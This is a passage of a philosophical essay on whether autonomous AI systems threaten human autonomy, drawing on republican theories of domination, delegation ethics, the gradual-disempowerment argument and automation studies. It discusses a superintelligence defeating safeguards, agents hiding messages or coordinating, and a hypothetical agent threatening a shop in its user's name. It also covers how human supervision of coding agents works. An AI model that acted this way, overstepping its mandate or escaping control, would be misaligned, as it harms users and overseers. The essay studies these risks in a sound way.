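The reply fails if the owner loses control too, because someone who can no longer direct a system cannot dominate anyone through it. If the system is an agent, it may have become the master, but if it isn't, republicans would have to treat it like a flood and direct their complaint at whoever built it or failed to regulate it. A superintelligence that ran the world's infrastructure without qualifying as an agent would be a catastrophe for human choice, though strictly speaking no one would be dominated. Sparrow's argument therefore depends on whether the machine is an agent, as well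 as on how much it can do.

Niko Kolodny, the critic Pettit is answering, would trace the problem to people in every case. He thinks people's real objection is to ranking below another person, and that ranking below a collective body makes no sense. By the same reasoning, nobody could rank below a machine, only below the people who gave it its position. But on Kolodny's account, a powerful person who neither uses nor welcomes his power may not count as anyone's superior, so Torvald could solve Nora's problem by being entirely well disposed towards her. Anyone who thinks her problem would remain has a reason to prefer Pettit's account.

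Pettit's conditions give different results for different systems:

| System | Capacity to interfere | Whether those affected control it | Choices at stake | Who dominates, if anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Can make a room colder | Yes, if they can reset it | How warm to be at home | Nobody, unless a landlord has locked the setting |
| Loan-scoring system | Can lead to a refusal or worse terms | Only if they can learn the reasons and appeal | Buying a home, starting a business | The bank, if it answers to nobody |
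| AI agent with a user's credentials | Can spend her money, write in her name and hide messages | The user does, while she can notice and revoke access; the people it writes to do not | Her money, work and relationships | Perhaps the provider, if it can change the agent without her agreement; the agent itself only if it is aware of its power |
| Superintelligence, as Sparrow imagines it | Can interfere in almost anything | No | All of them | The machine, if it is an agent |

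The loan system is a less clear case than the table suggests. A bank that refuses a loan takes away nothing the applicant already had, so it may not be interfering in Pettit's sense. The philosopher Tom O'Shea has raised a similar worry about medicine, where a patient with impaired mobility may depend on someone's willingness to drive her to hospital. The bank also has less power if another nearby lender uses a different rule, and more if every lender has bought the same software.

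### What the argument proves

Suppose two towns let identical AI systems run their water, electricity and transport, and both systems behave perfectly for fifty years. Residents of the first town can vote to replace their system, but nobody in the second town can. Although the systems have done the same things, on the republican view only the second town has a master, assuming its system is an agent. If that is right, anyone who judges AI systems solely by how people use them, or by what the systems do, will overlook a harm.

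The example is a weaker objection to the view that everything depends on deployment context, because context includes safeguards and institutions, which the second town lacks. A superintelligence would be a better counterexample. If it could defeat every safeguard, the lack of control would come from its own abilities, and no choice of context would help. But nobody has built such a machine, and Pettit distinguishes a power that an agent has over someone now from the possibility that some agent might acquire one. That possibility is a risk, to be taken as seriously as it is probable, but it does not make anyone unfree today.

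Critics have often complained that republicans find domination everywhere, since a gentle giant could overpower most people he meets and any group of strangers could gang up on a passer-by. Pettit answers the second case by saying that strangers do not yet form an agent with that power if they have no shared understanding that the others would join in. By the same reasoning, many separate AI agents that happened to hold many people's passwords would not dominate those people merely because they might one day coordinate. The agents would come closer to domination if each could count on the others to join in.

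Even where the argument succeeds, autonomy is only part of the cause of the harm. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous but has too little power to threaten anyone's freedom. A landlord who can lock his tenants out of the building by pressing a button dominates them, though the button has no autonomy. If he replaces the button with an AI agent that decides when to lock the door, but which he can overrule, he still dominates them. If a tenants' committee gains the right to overrule the agent, the tenants are much freer, even though the agent is as autonomous as before whenever the committee doesn't intervene.

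A system is autonomous when no human controls it, but whether it dominates people depends on whether those people can control it. If nobody can control a powerful system, the people it affects can't either, so it dominates them. However, a system can run unsupervised for months while the people it affects remain able to step in. Autonomy can therefore contribute to domination, but it is not domination by itself.

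### A power to stop the system

If the problem is a lack of control, a reliable off switch seems like the obvious solution. Sparrow would say that a superintelligence could stop anyone from using it. Someone could reject that assumption about the machine and still accept everything he says about freedom. For existing systems, an off switch is a serious proposal, and whether it works depends on several things besides its technical design.

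The most important question is who holds the power to stop a system. If only the developer can stop a system on which a million people depend, those people need the developer's goodwill, and the developer has replaced the system as their possible master. Kolodny raises this objection against republican government in general, since whoever is strong enough to check the state seems strong enough to dominate everyone else. Pettit replies that a group can have the power to do one thing together without having the power to do others. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a joint plan for attacking cyclists. Similarly, a public body that could halt a system only under published conditions, and could not redirect it, would have much less power over people than a firm with full control. Courts would still need to oversee that body, because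 halting a system that runs a hospital is itself a drastic interference.

People must also be able to use the off switch without causing themselves too much hardship. Republican theorists often treat an employee as less dependent on her boss when she could easily find another job as good, and people are likewise less dependent on software they can easily replace. If stopping the system would cut off a town's water for a month, the residents will put up with a great deal before they stop it. They can make a shutdown less disruptive by keeping a spare control room and people who know how to run it, without changing how autonomous the system is.

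Making the two sides equally dangerous to each other also doesn't help enough. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally matched gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other by drawing first. He concludes that each dominates the other, though some philosophers deny that this is domination. People and a machine that could destroy each other would be in much the same position. An off switch makes the people freer if it works before the machine can retaliate, and freer still if they also have some say in what the machine does while it is running.

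The woman with the calendar agent can easily end its power over her by changing her password, unless it has already done something she can't undo. Her brother, whose dinner invitation the agent declined, has no control over its access.

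## Whether choosing to delegate preserves autonomy

The woman chose her calendar agent, but her brother did not. If delegation is harmless to anyone who chooses it, the agent threatens his autonomy but not hers, no matter how independently it acts.

Prunkl defends this idea about delegation with an example about two friends. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks John to buy her groceries and lets him choose them. He buys what he likes best or, ideally, what he thinks she would like. Prunkl argues that Sarah has not given up her autonomy, because nobody forced her to ask John or to eat what he bought. According to Prunkl, people who delegate keep their autonomy as long as they do so voluntarily and with informed consent, and this applies to AI systems in almost the same way as to friends.

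Sarah's freedom to leave the food uneaten matters more than it seems to, because it gives her the final say over her supper even though she let John choose the groceries. If he comes back with tripe, she can have toast instead. People who delegate to software often can't reject the result. If an agent accepts an offer for Sarah's flat, she can't decline the sale.

Prunkl then supposes that Sarah really had no time to shop and could only ask John. Sarah would depend on him, but Prunkl does not count that in itself as a loss of autonomy. People already depend on fire, electricity and one another, so hardly anyone would be autonomous if autonomy meant independence. She judges a dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible, but does not say what makes it so. A republican would ask whether Sarah could easily get her groceries another way, because if she couldn't, John would have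 power over her.

Formosa also distinguishes autonomy from independence, and points out that most people choose to depend on friends and family. He thinks depending on a robot nevertheless makes a person's autonomy vulnerable in new ways. A software update may leave the robot less able to help her, and the company behind it wants a profit, whereas her family may care about her. If such robots are expensive, people who can't afford them will also miss out on whatever autonomy they bring.

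### Authority over the choice, or control over the matter

Formosa and Prunkl disagree about large decisions, such as choosing a child's school, where Formosa sees a loss of autonomy even if the parent chose to delegate. He accepts that a better result or a lack of time may justify handing over an important decision, but he thinks the parent still loses some autonomy and that this should count against delegating.

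Prunkl and Formosa do not disagree about the groceries, because Formosa thinks that offloading unimportant choices can make people more autonomous, as it did for Sally and Sam. But suppose Sarah tells John to choose her husband, and says that she will marry whomever he picks. Nobody has pressured her, and she knows John's taste in men. If autonomy is authority over the choice to delegate, as in Prunkl's argument, Sarah is as autonomous as before, because she decided who should decide. If it is continuing control over the important parts of a life, as in Formosa's, she is less autonomous, because she no longer controls whom she will live with.

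Prunkl does not discuss a case like this. She claims only that delegation is not in itself a loss, so she could add that some delegations are losses for another reason. The two ideas are also partly compatible, because Sarah uses her authority on one afternoon, while her control over her marriage, or her lack of it, lasts for years. Similarly, a man who freely gambles away his savings exercises his agency when he gambles but has less of it afterward. His choice may affect whom he can blame, but he still has fewer options.

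Gerald Dworkin defended something close to the authority view in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988). He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences. By this definition, a monk who has thought about it and wants to live under his abbot's orders can be autonomous, although he decides little about his day. Dworkin refused to make independence a condition of autonomy, partly because loyalty and commitment would then count against autonomy. For example, someone who promises to help a friend move house on Saturday gives up some independence, because she is no longer free to spend the day as she pleases.

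The monk is a problem for Formosa, because it seems odd to tell someone who has found the life he wants that he has too little control over it. But Dworkin's test is about a capacity that the monk has to keep. If after thirty years of obedience he can no longer ask whether he still wants to obey, he fails the test, even though he passed it as a novice.

Floridi and Cowls turn the idea of authority into a rule for AI. Under their "decide-to-delegate" model, people choose what to hand over and can reverse that choice. Sarah's shopping easily meets both conditions, but real delegations often meet them only in part.

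### Delegating under pressure

Suppose a freelance translator charges £80 for a contract that takes her a day. Her rivals start giving their first drafts to an AI agent and charge £30. She would lose most of her clients if she kept working by hand, so she starts using an agent too. Nobody threatened her, and she knows exactly what the agent does.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice is voluntary. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that other people can narrow someone's options without making her choice involuntary, if they act within their rights. The translator's rivals have a right to cut their prices, so on his view she delegates voluntarily. Serena Olsaretti argued in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. On that view, whether the translator delegates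 voluntarily depends on how badly she needs the money.

Either way, she loses her option when translating by hand stops paying, before she delegates anything. Forbidding her to use the agent would only make her poorer. System autonomy contributes to this loss, because her rivals could not charge £30 if the agent needed constant supervision. But the loss comes about because her rivals delegate, so her own consent, however sound, does not address it.

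Time pressure is different because it may pass. Sarah is busy this week but can do her own shopping next week. The danger is that an arrangement made in a hurry continues after the pressure has ended. A hospital might let software decide which patients to treat first during an epidemic, when its doctors have no time to argue, and still be using it three years later. How much the doctors' consent means by then depends on whether they could go back to making the decision themselves.

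### Delegations that people cannot take back

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, even if he signed it willingly. "It is not freedom," Mill wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Mill's reason for leaving people alone in matters that concern only themselves was respect for their liberty. A man who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide.

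Dworkin disagreed about what the example shows. He thought a person could coherently want to live at another's command and endorse that wish on reflection. If so, he concluded, the objection to voluntary slavery must come from some value other than autonomy. Mill looks at how much liberty the man will have for the rest of his life, as Formosa would, while Dworkin looks at how the man regards the arrangement.

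Mill objects to handing over everything for good, so he and Dworkin need not disagree about more limited commitments. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. He can't change his mind for an hour, but the crew may do only one thing with their power, for a purpose he chose, and they untie him when the danger has passed. Someone who tells a banking agent to refuse all gambling payments for a year, whatever she says in the meantime, does much the same.

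Few people will ever sign such a contract with a machine, but a delegation can become hard to reverse without one. After five years, the woman's calendar agent has a record of which meetings she can skip, which commitments it has made for her and to whom, and her mother's preference for Thursdays. She still has the right to dismiss the agent and could do so in a minute, but doing its work herself would take weeks of confusion, and longer if her own skill has faded. By then, some of the people she deals with may accept appointments only from other agents.

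A longtime human secretary could become just as hard to replace, so this problem does not depend on system autonomy. But it brings the two views of delegation closer together. Formosa would count the growing difficulty of dismissing the system as a loss of control. Anyone who accepts the decide-to-delegate model has to count it too, because the model requires that people be able to reverse their choice, and that ability is worth little if it is too hard to use.

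### Agreeing to something unforeseeable

Sarah does not know what John will buy, but her consent is informed because she knows that he will come back with food and can't spend more than the £40 she gave him. Informed consent requires knowing the range of likely results. Similarly, a patient who agrees to an operation doesn't know how it will turn out but does know roughly what could happen and how often. If John spent the £40 on a raffle ticket, Sarah could fairly complain, because she only agreed to him buying food.

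When an AI agent chooses how to reach a goal, its user may not know what methods it might use. Suppose she asks it to get a refund for a broken kettle. It might write a polite letter, threaten the shop with legal action in her name, or post a harsh review under her account. She agreed to the goal, but if she had no reason to expect threats, it is hard to argue that she agreed to them. Acting in her name without her agreement is a separate harm from disrupting her plans, because it would remain even if the threat worked and she never heard of it.

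Telling her more may not help much. Formosa discusses what Helen Nissenbaum calls the "transparency paradox" of privacy policies. A policy short enough to understand can't accurately describe where people's data goes, and an accurate one is too complex to understand, so people can't properly consent to either. Permissions for AI agents have the same problem. "Manage my email" is easy to understand but covers almost anything, and nobody could even write an accurate list of everything the agent might do, because its developer doesn't know all of it.

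Limits work better than descriptions here. The user could bar her agent from spending more than £50, writing to strangers or mentioning lawyers. She then needs to know only what the agent can't do, which is much easier than predicting what it will do. These limits reduce the agent's powers without requiring anyone to watch it, so they can make her consent better informed while leaving the agent nearly as autonomous as before. But if the agent can get round the £50 limit, she has agreed to something she doesn't understand.

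### Which humans decide

Prunkl raises a different objection to the decide-to-delegate model, which is that Floridi and Cowls do not make clear which humans should do the deciding. They might mean users, operators, citizens, or everybody. She notes that each answer would place very different demands on the design of systems and on how society governs them. For software that assesses loan applications, the answers might look like this:

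| Who decides whether to delegate | What the bank would have to do |
|---|---|
| The user, here the bank itself | Nothing beyond choosing to use the software |
| The operators, here its loan officers | Let an officer take any case back from the software |
| Each person affected, here every applicant | Offer a human decision, on equal terms, to anyone who asks for one |
| Citizens, through their legislature | Follow whatever rules the legislature sets, including a ban |

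If the user is the one who decides whether to delegate, the bank satisfies the model by buying the software. The bank delegates voluntarily and can inform itself as well as it likes, but this does not protect the autonomy of the applicants, who delegated nothing. Applicants also have little power to refuse. Someone who ticks a box to accept automated assessment, knowing that every lender in town has the same box, is in the same position as the translator.

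A bank could probably let each loan applicant decide whether an AI system judges her application, which would respect her authority. But a city can't ask every pedestrian for permission before it allows self-driving cars, and one person's refusal would bind everyone else. People also don't normally expect this kind of veto over human decisions, and loan applicants never agreed to be judged by a tired clerk.

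People who never chose a system therefore need protection other than individual consent. They can have a right to be given reasons for a decision and to appeal it, and they can decide together, as citizens, what banks may delegate. Both protections depend on institutions that respond to them, and widespread delegation may weaken those institutions.

### When everybody delegates

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system trying to take it from them. Each step might look reasonable to whoever takes it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

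1. Economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people, for example as workers and taxpayers. People also steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. AI systems become more competitive than people in almost every role, including making decisions and keeping others company.
3. Managers and officials come under pressure to replace people with AI, and those who resist lose out to those who don't.
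4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent citizens whose work brings in nothing.
5. Losses in one area make losses elsewhere harder to repair. Voters might want to restrain companies that replace their workers, but those companies can use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion.
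6. Eventually people can't recover their influence. Since human beings need a lot of resources to live well, this could even end in extinction.

Delegation can take away people's power without anyone noticing when it happens. Suppose a port employs 1,000 dockers, who can close it by going on strike. If the manager replaces one of them with a machine, the rest can still close it. Once she has replaced 950, the remaining 50 can stop very little. No single replacement destroyed the dockers' power, and each saved money. The dockers made none of these decisions. In much of the delegation that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, one person similarly hands over work that gave somebody else influence.

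The pressure in step 3 can exist even if no one wants less human control. Defenders of the argument sometimes imagine two rival teams, each made up of people and an AI system. One team asks its system to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other asks for the same, but only if its people are sure to stay in charge. If that condition makes the second team any less powerful, the first team wins, and its people may no longer be in charge. The model assumes that the weaker team does not survive and that the teams can't make an agreement, so it shows the effect of unrestrained competition but not how much competition there will be.

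### Who would be left with power

Tom Davidson doubts that the process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, he argues that the convincing versions either need misaligned AI, which does not pursue what people want, or end with power in the hands of a few people. If human labour becomes worthless, people will still own capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earn wages, governments can tax those wages. Even if AI produces most culture, people with money will decide what succeeds. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson guesses that a disaster in which aligned AI leaves all humans powerless is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from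 misaligned AI.

This is a strong objection to the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but it gives the dockers much less reassurance. Davidson himself expects wealth to become highly concentrated and finds it plausible that most people would gradually lose influence while a few owners kept theirs. For anyone concerned about ordinary people's autonomy, that outcome would already be most of the harm.

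Defenders reply that owning something is different from controlling it. Shares and tax revenue are worth something only while a state enforces the owners' claims, and a person who loses her savings today can at least go back to work. They also point out that British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, though he has no real say in how the government spends it. This comparison is of limited help because Parliament won that power by beheading Charles I and driving out James II, which is closer to a violent takeover than to gradual delegation.

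The reply about culture is better. Davidson relies on consumers to reject whatever harms them, but people learn from their culture what to want. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, their preferences are no longer an independent check on that material. The loss would then extend to authenticity as well as agency.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent and that aligned AI might give them more effective control over their situation, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, takes the opposite view. He imagines an AI that acts in everybody's best interests and decides so much better than people do that deciding for oneself becomes irrational. He compares this to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which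 a guardian decides for an adult who can't look after his own interests.

Their disagreement repeats the one about Sarah's husband on a larger scale. Davidson cares whether the decisions are good for people or are what they would have wanted, while Krook thinks that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. Krook supports this with a comparison to slave owners' claims that enslaved people were happy, which he rightly rejects. But enslaved people never agreed to their condition, and their owners had every reason to lie, so the comparison doesn't settle whether people may freely accept a good guardian. Mill's argument fits better. A population that could dismiss its AI guardian would be in something like Odysseus's position, but if it couldn't, each later generation would be bound by an agreement it never made.

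### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues, like Krook, leave out society's response. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, although people who see a danger also organise against it. He compares this response to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail can make it fail, whatever the state of its accounts. People may likewise act on what they expect of AI before it arrives. Jedlička calls the upheaval this could cause a "social singularity", and argues that it might change the course of events in ways that no smooth extrapolation would predict. Davidson adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI.

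Kulveit and colleagues address resistance in step 5, where they argue that people would have to resist through institutions which the same pressures were already weakening. This explains how resistance could fail, but doesn't show that it must. Whether it fails probably depends on timing. When the manager has replaced 100 dockers, the other 900 can still strike for a limit on further replacements. The dockers have the most reason to strike once 950 have gone, but by then they can't. A slow process gives people more time to react, as Davidson says, but also makes it easier to put off reacting until it is too late.

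### Autonomy, competition and replacement

Kulveit and colleagues describe a harm that no single delegation causes, so checking each system's design and each user's consent would miss it. But this harm need not come from the systems' autonomy. Suppose the port replaces its 1,000 dockers with cranes that 20 people steer from an office. The cranes have very little autonomy, since they do nothing without an operator, yet 980 people have lost their influence over the port because the machines let 20 people do the work of 1,000.

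The 20 operators could have closed the port as easily as the 1,000 dockers could, perhaps more easily. If the port also replaces the operators with cranes that run themselves, no worker can close it. Productive machines concentrate influence in fewer people, and autonomy lets an owner do without those people too. Autonomy matters more in step 4 than it would in a single workplace because a ruler who needs even a few thousand soldiers and officials has to keep them on his side, and systems that work unsupervised remove that need.

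The context matters as much as the cranes' autonomy. If the port had no competitors, or if a law required every port to keep its operators, the manager could buy autonomous cranes without giving up human control. If she faces ruinous competition, she may have no choice but to give it up. The harm therefore comes from both together. This case lends some support to the tendency claim, because greater autonomy in systems makes it possible to replace more people, but it doesn't support the claim that the trade-off is inherent.

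Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI autonomy among their proposals but regard them as stopgaps. A country that requires human operators will lose trade to one that doesn't, unless the two agree on a common rule. Citizens can press their governments to agree only while those governments still need their support.

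## What studies of people working with automation show

Sally's tea robot shows that a person can gain autonomy from a more autonomous system, but one invented case can't show how often this happens. Experiments can help, because a researcher can give people the same task in the same setting, change only how much of it a machine does, and see whether they end up worse off as the machine does more.

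However, researchers rarely measure autonomy itself. They usually measure either felt control, which is a person's sense that she is causing what happens, or competence, which is her ability to do a task or catch a machine's mistakes. A toddler turning the toy steering wheel of a fairground car feels in control but has no influence over where the car goes. The woman with the calendar agent might forget how to find a date that suits six people and lose nothing she cares about. Competence matters to her autonomy when she needs it to do something she values or to take a decision back from the agent.

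### Felt control

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory to supervise a simulated flight. None had particular expertise in controlling an aircraft. In each trial, software detected another aircraft on the flight path. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to carry out the change. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level, the autopilot chose the heading; at the third, it also set the heading; and at the fourth, it did everything while the participant watched. Each participant completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order.

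After each level, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. Berberian and colleagues also measured this feeling indirectly, by asking participants to estimate the delay between the button press and a message reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked. The true delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. The time between a movement and its effect seems shorter to people when they act deliberately than when they move involuntarily, so longer estimates suggest that participants felt less in control.

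With each step up in automation, participants' ratings of control fell and their estimates of the delay grew, although estimates of the shortest delay did not change reliably. At the top level participants pressed nothing and judged the delay from a light and a sound, so comparing this level with the others means comparing watching with acting. But the three lower levels all ended with the same button press, and felt control fell across those too. Participants at the third level were in much the same position as someone who approves an AI agent's plan. They took the final step, but felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre when the machine had worked it out.

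This supports the tendency claim for felt control, though the sample was small and each person gave only one rating per level. It is weaker evidence about autonomy. Participants correctly felt that they were contributing less, but the heading of a simulated aircraft didn't affect their lives. A pilot who had spent years learning to make such choices might mind losing them.

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found that people who are steering continuously can feel more in control as automation increases. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor in the middle of a bar that moved unpredictably across a screen. They weren't told that a computer was reducing their errors by a fixed percentage. At 33% automation, a cursor that would have been 30 pixels off target appeared 20 pixels off.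 At 100%, it stayed in the middle whatever they did. After each trial of about 17 seconds, they rated their control over the cursor from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment by Ueda and colleagues, participants felt more in control with 33% automation than with no help, but at 100% they felt less in control than with no help. Even so, their ratings of their own performance kept rising up to 100%, apparently because they mistook much of the machine's success for their own. After testing levels between 80% and 95% in a second experiment, the researchers concluded that the feeling of control starts to decline above 90%.

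*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which people felt more in control when a computer helped them, even though the experimenters had told them about the help. Ignorance of the help therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. The review also reports cases where felt control falls for reasons unrelated to automation. People feel less in control when they order somebody else to do something than when they do it themselves, and the mere presence of another person or a robot can make people feel less in control even when they fully control the outcome.

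People can thus feel more in control while their actual control falls, or feel less in control while it stays the same. Ueda and colleagues suggest that leaving operators a small part of the work may be enough to preserve their sense of control. Such an arrangement might keep a driver alert, but it would give her almost no control over the car. Pagliari and colleagues accept that creating illusions of control raises ethical questions, which they would weigh against the benefit of keeping operators engaged.

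### Knowing what the system will do next

A supervisor may feel out of control because she can't influence a system or because she doesn't know what it is about to do. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), Le Goff, Rey and colleagues addressed the second problem without giving supervisors more influence. In two experiments with an aircraft supervision task, they used messages to tell supervisors what the system would do next. The messages improved performance and made people more willing to accept the system. Pagliari and colleagues report that displaying a system's intentions during a supervision task also increased the supervisor's sense of control.

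This result is relevant to whether the harm comes from a system's autonomy or from its unpredictability. A message announcing a left turn lets people prepare for the turn but doesn't change who decides to make it. If people feel more in control when they receive such messages, part of what they lacked was the ability to predict what the system would do, and a designer can provide that without making the system less autonomous.

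If the supervisor can overrule the system, the messages might increase her actual control as well as her knowledge, because an announcement gives her time to object. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to vary the messages and the power to overrule independently.

Readily accepting an announced manoeuvre helps a supervisor if the manoeuvre is safe but does harm if it is a mistake. Messages that restore people's sense of control may also make them less critical, so a good test would include announcements of wrong decisions.

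### Taking over when automation fails

When an autopilot fails in mid-air, the pilot's ability to fly the plane matters more than how much control the pilot feels. In a 2014 meta-analysis, researchers combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. A score of 1 means that a measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means that it fell with every increase, and 0 means that there was no consistent relationship.

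| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped people while it worked and left them less able to cope when it stopped. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. In medicine, an example would be software that suggests a diagnosis compared with software that chooses the treatment. The correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure seems to come from only two of the six experiments.

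This is some of the best evidence for a tendency, because the task stayed the same within each experiment. It also supports Formosa and Corti's distinction between a machine that advises and one that decides, since people seem to follow a situation more closely when they have to choose what to do about it. But what participants lost was competence, and probably only temporarily. Most were students who had not forgotten how to do the task by hand after one session, though some had probably lost track of what was happening.

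The size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using experimental data to predict how people will perform with reasonably complex systems, because they think such systems differ in kind from simple ones. Power station operators, for example, work in teams, follow procedures and practise for emergencies. Any of these might make a sudden breakdown easier for them to handle than for a student alone at a screen in an experiment.

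Automation bias is more dangerous when a system keeps running but is wrong, because people at least notice when it stops. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not point it out. In an error of commission, someone follows the system's mistaken advice. If the woman's calendar agent warns her about clashing appointments, she may miss a clash it failed to flag, or cancel a lunch because it wrongly reported one.

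Keeping people formally in charge does not reliably prevent such errors. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment in which a car reminded its drivers to hold the wheel and watch the road. The drivers did so, but they were still not engaged in driving and failed to stop the car from hitting an object.

### Losing skills and never learning them

A simulator session is too short to show whether people lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They compared examinations the doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a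 growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) after.

If the software caused this drop, doctors who had become used to it found fewer growths when they worked without it. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For instance, the centres carried out many more examinations in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that each doctor had practised on more than 2,000 patients. The doctors may still have known what an adenoma looks like but searched less carefully.

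The result provides little evidence about the effects of system autonomy, because the software has hardly any. It marks a spot on a screen, and the doctor decides whether to look closer and what to remove. If doctors' competence can decline even when they make the final decision, then leaving that decision to humans isn't enough to preserve their competence. The doctors also kept their freedom to make decisions. Patients' autonomy was most at risk, since someone with an undetected cancer may lose many later choices.

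Beginners who use automation may never acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 programmers, most of them junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Half had access to an AI assistant that could read their code and write a correct solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had worked by hand. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant's users finished the programming task about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

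Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by habit. Those who had it write all their code, or who gradually handed the work over, averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain the code, or who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged at least 65%, almost the same as the programmers without AI.

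This suggests that design could offset much of the harm, for example with an assistant that explains an error before it offers a correction. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these habits, and curious programmers may both ask more questions and learn more, whatever tool they have. A better test would randomly assign programmers an assistant that explains or one that only writes the code. Participants also took the quiz right after the task, so it didn't measure what they would remember, or have caught up on, a month later.

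A person can also decide that a skill isn't worth learning. A biologist who needs one short program has little reason to study the library behind it, and leaving the work to an assistant may serve her values well. A junior programmer has more to lose, because her career depends on the skill and she can't take the work back from an assistant if she can't find its mistakes. Floridi and Cowls's requirement that people be able to reverse a delegation would then not protect her in practice.

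Formosa worried about the skills people need to be autonomous, such as reflecting critically on their values, and neither study measured those. Someone may get worse at spotting growths or debugging code while remaining just as good at deciding how to live.

### AI in everyday use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied authenticity more directly in *Who's in Charge?* They used an AI classifier to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week. They looked for conversations that might lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act in ways that did not fit her values. A person who sends her partner a message exactly as Claude wrote it might be acting in a way that does not fit her values.

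Conversations with severe potential to distort a user's beliefs were rare, at about 1 in 1,300. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others. But when they seemed to have actually adopted Claude's value judgements or acted on its words, their ratings were lower than usual, and some expressed regret.

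These numbers are the classifier's inferences from text. Sharma and colleagues did not measure anyone's values before and after a conversation, and people also get bad advice from friends, so the figures don't show how much worse off Claude made its users. Claude only answered messages. Users made every choice themselves, and many asked to be told what to think or do. If the classifier is right, a system with very little autonomy can threaten authenticity, as the adviser in Mitelut and colleagues' simulations did.

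Anthropic examined a much more autonomous product in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that can edit files and run commands. Its users can approve each action separately or let it proceed by itself. New users let it approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from its user and the next.)

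Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. In Feng and colleagues' terms, users move from approver towards observer. If Anthropic is right, people can give a system more autonomy without supervising it less attentively. On the most complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, so an agent that asks questions can do some of the supervision itself. This depends on the agent recognising when it is unsure, an ability that Rabanser and colleagues found to be uneven.

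The figures also support a less reassuring interpretation. Users who approve each action individually can refuse one, so they have less need to interrupt. Once they stop doing so, interrupting is their main way to object, and they could interrupt nearly twice as often and still stop fewer mistakes than before. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic counted interruptions but did not establish how many harmful actions users failed to stop. It was also studying its own product and has a commercial interest in showing that customers can supervise the agent.

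### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

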